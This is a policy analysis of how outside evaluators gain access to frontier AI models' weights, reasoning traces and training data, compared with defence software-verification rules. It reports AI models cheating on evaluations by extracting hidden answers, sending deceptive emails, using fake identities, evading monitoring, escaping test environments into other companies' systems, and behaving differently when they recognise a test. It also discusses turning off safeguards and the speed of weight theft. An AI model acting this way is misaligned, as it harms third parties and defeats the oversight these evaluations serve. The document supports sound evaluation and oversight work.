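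The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with some safeguards off. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key classifiers that detect and block dangerous cyber activity. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring.

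According to Nolan, a private testing company called Irregular misconfigured an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model broke into another company's systems.

The defence clauses do not cover the risk that code attacks a third party's systems during a test. Clause 252.227-7994 lets the owner named in the legend sue a verifier that leaks its code, but it gives the third party no rights. The drafters had little reason to consider this risk, because flight software on a test bench rarely attacks other systems.

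### What METR sees, and what it signs

The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, has published unusually frank accounts of its access terms. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. It used both through an API, which lets users send requests to a model running on someone else's servers, so OpenAI did not have to share the weights.

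METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. Evaluators can use this text to check whether the model's reasoning identifies the task as a test, and METR found a good deal of reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a setup guide for its coding software.

Even with this access, METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own figures. It tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task the model completes half the time. But the model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer, that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval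 of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also warned that later models might learn to hide misbehaviour from a developer's monitoring. Testing before release could not rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

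METR did this work under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions, and it could freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. However, OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice about the NDA and OpenAI's approval.

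METR argues in defense of the arrangement that developers share more technical detail if they can check a report for accidental leaks. That seems right, and the small company in the drone case would want the same check. But a communications team is an odd choice for finding trade secrets, because it normally looks after a company's reputation. An informal understanding also gives an evaluator little to rely on if the developer's managers change.

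In one public list of deletions, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the August 2025 report on GPT-5 omitted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that the omissions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. The reasoning extracts are probably the greatest loss to other researchers, who could have used them to check METR's interpretation.

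### Reading a developer's internal documents

Anthropic has let METR examine its internal evidence as well as its models. To review the company's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR tried to indicate which conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see. In March 2026, after reading the unredacted text, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published two versions of this review, each covering a different version of the report, and explained in an appendix how the two reviews differed.

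This access did not keep METR from criticising Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May 2026, after seeing non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. The episode is good evidence that an evaluator under secrecy duties can publish an unwelcome finding, but it can't show how often developers block such findings, because the public would probably never hear of the blocked ones.

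METR's widest access came in a pilot exercise that began in February 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to the announcement reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. They had no approval rights over the final report, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

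A company in this exercise could therefore remove a fact but not rewrite a conclusion. This is better for the evaluator than OpenAI's right to approve the whole account, though removing facts can still weaken a report. If a company refused to let METR describe three occasions when an AI agent evaded the company's monitoring, METR could still write that the monitoring had gaps, but readers could not judge how serious they were.

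According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, although developers give it free access and usage credits. It still depends on developers for access. METR produced 12 of the 15 evaluation reports on its list in partnership with them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, so METR didn't need their cooperation.

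Evaluators also need their own rules for keeping secrets, particularly if they work for several competing developers. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The clause for defence verifiers requires "all reasonable steps" and leaves the details to the contract.

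The table sets out the known terms, including those reported for a new federal framework.

| Examination | What evaluators could see | Place and time | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, agreements with five developers | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; access to weights undisclosed | Classified settings possible; length undisclosed | NDA terms and any developer veto undisclosed in NIST's announcement |
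| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Two models with key cyber classifiers off | Test environment with internet access | The institute made the 19 unauthorised actions public |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning text, questionnaire answers | Through an API; length undisclosed | Standard NDA; OpenAI had to approve the account |
| METR, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Unredacted reports and other internal evidence | Separate reviews from 2025 to May 2026 | METR published criticism based partly on non-public evidence |
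| METR, pilot with four developers | Internal models, raw reasoning text, non-public information | Began in February 2026 | Companies approved the use of their evidence, but not the final report |
| Federal voluntary framework | Closed models close to release | High-security storage, up to 30 days | Full terms undisclosed |

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The federal framework is based on Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, its developer can volunteer to give the government access, and the developer and the government can choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early to strengthen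 the security of critical infrastructure.

The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to these partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before release, but the public release may come after the release to partners. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January. The order does not guarantee the government any access in March.

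Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, the protection and use of intellectual property, and nondisclosure. The order leaves their content to the framework. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose model leaked from a government computer could not sue under the order itself. The developer would need a contract or another legal ground. An express promise of secrecy would help, since the Supreme Court relied on such a promise in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*

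The White House announced in August that it had finished its AI framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration decided to give details only to participating companies and not to publish the text (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings with companies on 4 August. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. The officials encouraged companies to submit models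 as close as possible to release.

Employees would also have limited access to the models during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who could otherwise use a powerful model inside the company while officials were still testing it. But the reported wording could refer to government employees, in which case the limit would mainly protect the developer's secrets.

The storage requirement suggests that someone may make a separate copy of the model, including its weights, for the review. But neither the order nor these reports make clear who would run the secure environment or whether officials could inspect the weights. An outside verifier is in an even weaker position, because the order lets developers give access to "the Federal Government" and does not mention its contractors.

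### The attempt to obtain the terms

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the Trump administration's AI testing framework, its participants and its legal basis, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The administration declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

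In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the records. One is the pre-release review framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another, also seven pages, is a draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI developers that identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before release. The government argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

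That last argument is an ordinary commercial one, like those that protect source code from disclosure under the same act. The case for withholding the framework is harder to assess. The government relies on Exemption 1, which protects properly classified national security information, but in August a White House official suggested the framework was unclassified, defending the secrecy to Axios by saying that officials need not broadcast things merely because they are unclassified. Officials could have classified the text later, or it could contain details of the classified benchmarks.

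The government also invokes Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice. The exemption fits the draft order better than it fits the framework, because officials had already gone through the framework with several companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

Some secrecy is justified here. Publishing the exact threshold for a dangerous cyber capability could help a developer train a model to score just below it, and describing the secure environment could help someone steal the model. Neither reason applies to terms on how long officials may keep a model or whether they may show it to a contractor. The Department of War publishes the equivalent terms for missile software, and contractors can comment on them.

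### How voluntary the framework is

The order forbids anyone to read it as authorising mandatory licensing. Critics argue that the government's conduct since the order has made cooperation hard to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, removing them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also sees a de facto licensing regime.

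These events show that the government can delay a release, but not that it can make a developer hand over weights or answer questions, because export controls restrict who may receive a model and give officials no right to examine one. A developer that fears another ban may well offer access anyway. Its lawyers would then negotiate confidentiality terms with an agency that could keep the product off the market.

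The framework could also affect evaluators abroad. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute might need US government approval to test an American model before release.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An auditor whom a developer turned away could complain that the company had broken its word, but a moral commitment would not legally compel the company to grant access.

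### Bills that would make access compulsory

Congress could replace these permissions with a legal duty. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the bill with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

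The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would change evaluators' work the most because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This resembles the defence arrangement in which officials read files on the contractor's premises without taking copies. Working on site would avoid the dispute over delivering weights, and evaluators could also question the engineers. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

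Requiring developers to submit their models for evaluation does not by itself entitle anyone to weights or training data. A regulator could carry out an evaluation through an API, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the evaluators were contractors, separate secrecy terms would also be needed, because clause 7994 would not cover material they received directly from a developer.

### Compared with the defence rules

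When a programme office sends the drone's navigation module to a verifier for oversight, it relies on a licence it already holds. The small company that owns the module can ask for an NDA but cannot refuse the release or impose extra terms. A frontier developer, by contrast, can refuse METR or CAISI access at the start, and if it agrees to access, the two sides negotiate the terms. The developer's position is close to that of a commercial software vendor under the DFARS.

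The two systems also differ in who controls the findings. In the drone case, the small company cannot stop the government from publishing test results if the government has unlimited rights in them. OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on non-public information. METR had no government customer with a separate right to the results, so if OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, only OpenAI and METR might have known about it.

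Anthropic gave METR interviews and written answers, which a defence verifier cannot expect. The data-rights clauses cover recorded information, such as code, drawings and test results. They do not entitle a verifier to interview the engineer who designed the navigation filter or to get written answers about faults that the company noticed but never recorded. A programme office that wanted this help would have to write it into the development contract as a separate service.

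## What an access agreement for model weights would need to cover

Suppose the AI developer in the drone case agrees to let the programme office's verifier examine the weights of its maintenance model, which turns sensor logs into instructions for mechanics. Clause 252.227-7994 would not protect the weights because the government holds no copy of them, so the developer and the verifier would have to write their own agreement. They could start from the defence terms, which contractors already know. But the Department of War wrote those terms for files like the navigation module, and all but a few would need changes to work for weights.

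| Term | Defence version | Result for weights | What the agreement would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Advice on overseeing one programme, as stated in the verifier's contract | Needs rewriting | The exact model versions, records and staff the verifier may examine, with room to follow up surprises |
| Sole purpose | Use only to perform the verifier's contract | Carries over | Use only for the assessment |
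| One computer at a time | Applies to restricted-rights programs unless the developer's contract permits more | Fails | A named group of secured machines, with as many chips as the tests require |
| No reverse engineering | An ambiguous ban | Fails | A list of permitted operations, and a ban on rebuilding the model elsewhere |
| Notice | The owner learns of the access within 30 days | Needs rewriting | Approval before access, and notice of a suspected leak within an hour |
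| Direct NDA | On the owner's request, with extra terms only if both sides agree | Needs rewriting | Secrecy duties on both sides, and limits on what the developer may redact |
| No competing use | No use of the material to compete for contracts | Carries over, with an addition | Also no training of a rival model on the outputs |
| Destruction of copies | Within 30 days after a standalone agreement ends; no such duty for covered support contractors | Needs rewriting | No copies outside the secured machines, and one sealed copy for later checks |
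| Indemnity | Unlimited cover for the government's losses | Fails as the main protection | Insurance up to a stated sum, and strict security |

### Why leaked weights are worse than leaked code

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over a one-gigabit-per-second line, an intruder could copy the whole model from the verifier's office in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so the theft could be finished overnight while the office was empty.

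The same line would carry out the navigation module's source code much faster, in about a sixth of a second if it came to 20 megabytes. Weights are harder to steal because they are so large, and the agreement can take advantage of this. If the machines holding the model were capped at sending out one megabit a second, the theft would take about 93 days, and someone monitoring the network would have a good chance of noticing. The parties would have to write this cap into the agreement.

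Losing weights is worse than losing the navigation module because a thief can use them sooner. A rival that stole the module would have to understand it, adapt it to different sensors and test it, while a thief with the complete weights, enough chips and a program to run them could be using the model the same day. OpenAI accepts a similar risk when it publishes a model's weights. According to its *gpt oss* model card, once the models are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them to get around their safety training, and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access.

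The 30-day notice period is far too long for model weights. The developer should approve the people and machines before access begins. It should also hear of a suspected leak within an hour, while there may still be time to cut the connection. Stopping a transfer partway helps because a copy with only half of a model's layers is close to useless.

After a leak, the developer can only seek compensation. Suppose it spent $300 million on the model, and the verifier has $5 million in assets and $20 million of insurance. The developer could recover at most $25 million, about 8 percent of what it spent, and the verifier would be bankrupt. Better-funded evaluators could not cover the loss either. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, less than a quarter of the model's cost. It also disclosed two security incidents that year, in which attackers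 stole an API key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that evaluators are targets.

An unlimited indemnity would give the verifier a strong reason to be careful, but it could also drive away small independent firms and leave the work to large ones that do other business with developers. It also would not help a hospital that a criminal attacked with a stolen model. A more sensible agreement would cap the verifier's liability at its insurance cover, except for deliberate theft, and make whoever runs the machines responsible for securing them.

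### Permitted operations

Words such as "use" and "modify" in the DFARS licences are too general for weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and some fine-tuning. White-box access lets evaluators read and change the internal calculations and choose how to train the model further.

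An agreement would need to list the actual operations:

- **Reading activations.** Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates between receiving a text and producing the next word. The verifier can train a small program, called a probe, to look for signs of deception in them.
- **Steering.** The verifier changes the activations while the model runs, for example to weaken a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test.
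- **Fine-tuning.** The verifier trains the model on new examples to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that its safety training has only suppressed.
- **Removing safeguards.** The verifier turns off the filters around the model, or uses a version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests.

The usual ban on reverse engineering could block much of this work. The developer's main fear is that someone will rebuild the model elsewhere, and the agreement can prohibit that specifically.

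Reading activations does not change the model, but fine-tuning can produce a version with no safeguards, which is more dangerous than the original. The agreement should therefore state who may run that version, whether it may connect to the internet, and when the verifier must delete it.

No list will cover every technique that researchers invent during a long review. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes a useful rule for this in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026): outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators do not need it or that an alternative works as well. The verifier would need to know what the internal team did to apply this rule, so the developer should also have to disclose its methods.

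### Activations, gradients and models trained on outputs

A review produces new material, some of which can reveal the model. The funding test would help little in deciding who may keep this material, because the developer normally paid for everything that makes it valuable.

Activations take up a lot of space. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, a short piece of text that the model processes as a unit. Each token would then produce about 3.3 megabytes of activations. A maintenance report of 1,000 tokens would produce 3.3 gigabytes, and about 300 reports would produce as much data as the weights themselves. Under the one-megabit cap, the verifier would need more than seven hours to send out the activations from a single report, so it would have to analyse them on the secured machines and take away only the results.

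A full set of gradients contains one number per weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on an example. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which this kind of access helped people recover parts of a model. Raw gradients should therefore stay on the secured machines too.

Probes are much safer to release. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest probe had about 30,000 parameters, far too few to hold a copy of any of these models. The agreement could let the verifier keep probes below a stated size once the developer has checked them for confidential material.

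A competitor can also train its own model on another model's outputs, a process called distillation. This takes a large number of outputs but doesn't require the weights. The verifier might have a legitimate reason to train a model on outputs too, such as building a classifier that sorts thousands of them into safe and unsafe. The agreement could allow the verifier to train models that only label text and forbid it from training models that generate text.

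### Which version, and which questions

From 2 to 9 April 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of the model for biological risks, with the filter for biological content turned off. This was a reasonable way to measure the model's biological knowledge, but the results may not apply to the finished product, because its weights might have changed and its filter was presumably on.

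An agreement can identify a model by its cryptographic hash, a short code, calculated from the model file, that changes if any weight changes. It should also record the system prompt, filters and other settings, because they affect how the same weights behave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a certification specify the model version, safety configuration and means of deployment it is based on, and lapse when they change materially. The parties would have to define a material change themselves, since there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new review.

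The agreement should cover model versions that a developer uses only internally, because the final version may be the wrong one to examine. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

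The outside investigation of that incident had too narrow a scope. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An agreement could instead set the purpose of a review, such as finding out whether the maintenance model could harm an aircraft, and let the verifier choose the questions.

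The developer or a third party should keep a sealed copy of the examined version for a few years, because destroying every copy at the end of the review would make it impossible to repeat the tests. If the verifier keeps the hash of that version, it can check later that the sealed copy is the one it examined.

### Dangerous findings

The verifier might find a short phrase that makes the maintenance model ignore all its safeguards. The phrase is not the developer's trade secret, and a defence contract would normally give the government unlimited rights in the finding. But anyone who read the finding could misuse the model, and the defence clauses have no category for information that endangers the public.

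The agreement could require the verifier to tell the developer about a fault within a day and allow a fixed time, such as 90 days, to fix it before publication. If the danger was immediate, the verifier would also need permission to warn the programme office at once. The verifier should report the fault publicly after the deadline even if the developer has done nothing, though it may have to leave out the phrase itself.

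Developers could use the same argument about danger to hide embarrassing results. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, would limit redactions to a fixed period and to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It also calls for evaluators to have direct access to the company's board.

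Even a fair redaction clause can leave little for readers to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers could tell how much was missing only because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

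*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the somewhat different terms that Apollo Research negotiated with OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms for interviews are sensible. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

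### Access without delivery

The safest way to protect weights is to have the verifier work where they are already held. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the evaluators can receive access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each assessment. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

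Several of the defence terms are much easier to satisfy if the verifier works on the developer's machines. The verifier has no copies to destroy, the developer knows who has opened what, and the one-computer limit is unnecessary. But the developer could watch the verifier's tests as they run. If it learned the questions, it could train the next model to answer them, deliberately or by accident.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect. The NDA should therefore bind both sides. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's tests without the evaluator's consent. The defence NDA imposes no such duty, because it protects only the owner of the code.

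The developer can also end access at any time unless the agreement prevents it. A verifier could ask for a minimum period of access, a written reason for any suspension, and the right to publish what it has found so far. These terms would not force a hostile developer to continue providing access, but they would make ending it public and possibly expensive.

A neutral party, such as a government laboratory, could run the machines instead. The developer could then no longer watch the tests or shut them down on its own. But it would have to let a copy of the weights leave its control, and the laboratory might be less secure than the developer. A classified government facility seems a reasonable compromise for a model that the military relies on, but the developer's premises are more realistic for most commercial models.

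### What secure enclaves can and cannot replace

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret questions from the standards group MLCommons. Google did not see the questions, and the evaluators did not receive the weights. The researchers believe this was the first test to protect both a company's frontier-class weights and another organisation's private benchmark.

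In this method, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a hash of all the software it is running. Each party compares that hash with one calculated from source code that it trusts. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The chip encrypts its working memory with a temporary key, runs the test and releases only the results that both parties approved. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the key.

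The developer may also want to hide some of the code that runs the model. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out those parts, provided that the software restricts them to a list of basic operations that cannot send data out. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code will not leak the questions.

An enclave could replace a promise not to copy the weights, a promise not to read the tests and a certificate that both sides have destroyed their files. The parties would still have to trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to collude against them. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip manufacturers to keep their questions from Google. A verifier testing a Google model might prefer another company's cloud.

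The pilot was also limited in scale. It used machines with one Nvidia H100 chip each, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The hypothetical one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips, and the protection would have to cover the connections between them. The method also works best for a fixed test that both sides approve beforehand. An interpretability researcher who chooses each experiment based on the results of the last would need approval for each new piece of code.

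Hardware can prove which model ran, but that doesn't prove it was the deployed model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes signed records showing that particular code produced an output with a given hash from an input with a given hash. If the developer loaded a safer model than the one it gives to mechanics, the review would be worthless even though the record was accurate. The agreement must therefore require the developer to provide the deployed version, and the verifier needs a way to confirm that it has.

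Even with an enclave, the contract must also specify who may publish the results, who pays for a mistake and what happens if the party hosting the enclave switches it off partway through the review.

### How deep the access should go

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for letting auditors look inside models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum. It argued that auditors can easily query a system many times and that the answers faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. Weaker access also carries less risk for the developer.

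Later evidence has weakened the claim about faithful answers by showing that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research measured this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when Apollo removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when Apollo inserted such passages. An evaluator with only black-box access could not have run this experiment.

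Sometimes a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its text. Apollo cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in 0.8 percent of cases, while its activations suggested awareness in 6.5 percent. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on how well the probes read those activations. But a verifier who saw only the text would have missed most of the suspected cases.

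Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor, compared with making more queries or training a larger probe. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. In detecting lies by language models, the first step into the hidden layers mattered most, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies the probe had not seen.

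The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not hold for frontier models, but they still suggest that the parties can bargain over access. The verifier might accept black-box access in return for a million free queries when it is checking whether the maintenance model gives accurate instructions, but it should insist on access to the model's activations when it is looking for hidden sabotage.

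Developers' first objection is that deeper access makes theft easier. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a summary of the 2024 argument, replies that evaluators could work in a secure room or run their tools on the model's internals without being able to copy the model. This seems a good way to guard against the theft of weights, as long as someone pays for the room and the tools.

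An access agreement can only partly protect trade secrets. An evaluator who learns an unusual training method at one developer will remember it when working for the next, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. The developer can split sensitive information among several evaluators so that nobody sees all of it, and the verifier can bar its staff from moving directly to a review of a rival. Both precautions are hard to take when so few people can do the work.

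The third objection is that a long review takes up employees' time and can delay a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison to save staff time. They also concede that the model may change so much during a longer review that the evaluators test an outdated version. Regular access throughout development would reduce this problem but take even more of the developer's staff time.

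Some advocates of deep access are evaluators who would benefit from it, and some opponents would rather not have inspectors. Brundage and colleagues offer a reasonable middle course, in which the depth of access depends on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. The top two of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. A report based on a week of black-box tests can still be useful if the auditor clearly states in it how limited the access was.

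### When the developer pays the verifier

The government pays a defence verifier, and the support-contractor rules keep out firms with ties to the main contractors. In AI, the developer often chooses the evaluator and controls its access, and may also pay it. An agreement for weights therefore has to include terms that make the evaluator independent, whereas a defence verifier is mostly independent already under the existing rules.

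Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter goes further, stating that developers should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment may depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider the payment rule insufficient because an auditor might soften a report in the hope of being hired again. They want researchers to make progress by the end of 2026 on finding payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the companies they audit. An industry fund or a government office could collect the fees and choose the auditor.

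Other professions often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

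Refusing payment does not by itself make an evaluator independent. METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties do not prove that METR has softened a finding, and it has criticised Anthropic in public, but they would probably disqualify some of its staff under the rules for financial auditors.

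A developer could also buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. An agreement could require the evaluator to disclose any acquisition offer from the developer and to stop the review if it accepts.

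People who move between the developer and the verifier create a similar conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, but a strict rule could exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models. They would let a recent employee of a developer work on a narrow technical part of an audit, but not lead the audit. The lead auditor could not hold a direct stake in the company, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs. The agreement should also stop the developer from recruiting the verifier's staff during the review and for perhaps a year afterwards, since an engineer who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient.

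## What an access agreement for training data would need to cover

A verifier with full access to the weights can study what the maintenance model does, but may still need the training data to find out why. The developer has less freedom to grant access to the data than to the weights, because other people wrote most of the documents, many describe living people, and some may have come from pirate sites.

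### What a verifier would look for

A developer might train its general model on 10 billion documents and then fine-tune it on the military's maintenance reports. The verifier could answer many of its questions using searches, samples and records, without receiving a copy of the data.

| Question | What could answer it without a copy | When the verifier has to read documents |
|---|---|---|
| Did test questions leak into training? | A search for matching passages, using hashes if the questions are secret | To judge whether a reworded passage gives away an answer |
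| Is there hazardous material, such as instructions for making a weapon? | An automated classifier run over everything | To judge how useful the flagged documents would be to an attacker |
| Did someone plant examples to corrupt the model? | A search for known triggers, and a comparison with trusted copies of public datasets | To find a trigger that nobody knows about yet |
| How much personal data is there? | A random sample, and searches for phone numbers or addresses | When only the context shows whom a passage describes |
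| Is the developer's account of its sources true? | Download logs, invoices and supplier licences | When records are missing or contradict each other |

Hashes let the verifier and the developer compare texts without showing them to each other. The verifier could hash every run of 13 words in its secret test questions, and the developer could check those hashes against every 13-word run in its data. The developer would learn the wording only of passages it already had. But this method misses translated or reworded questions.

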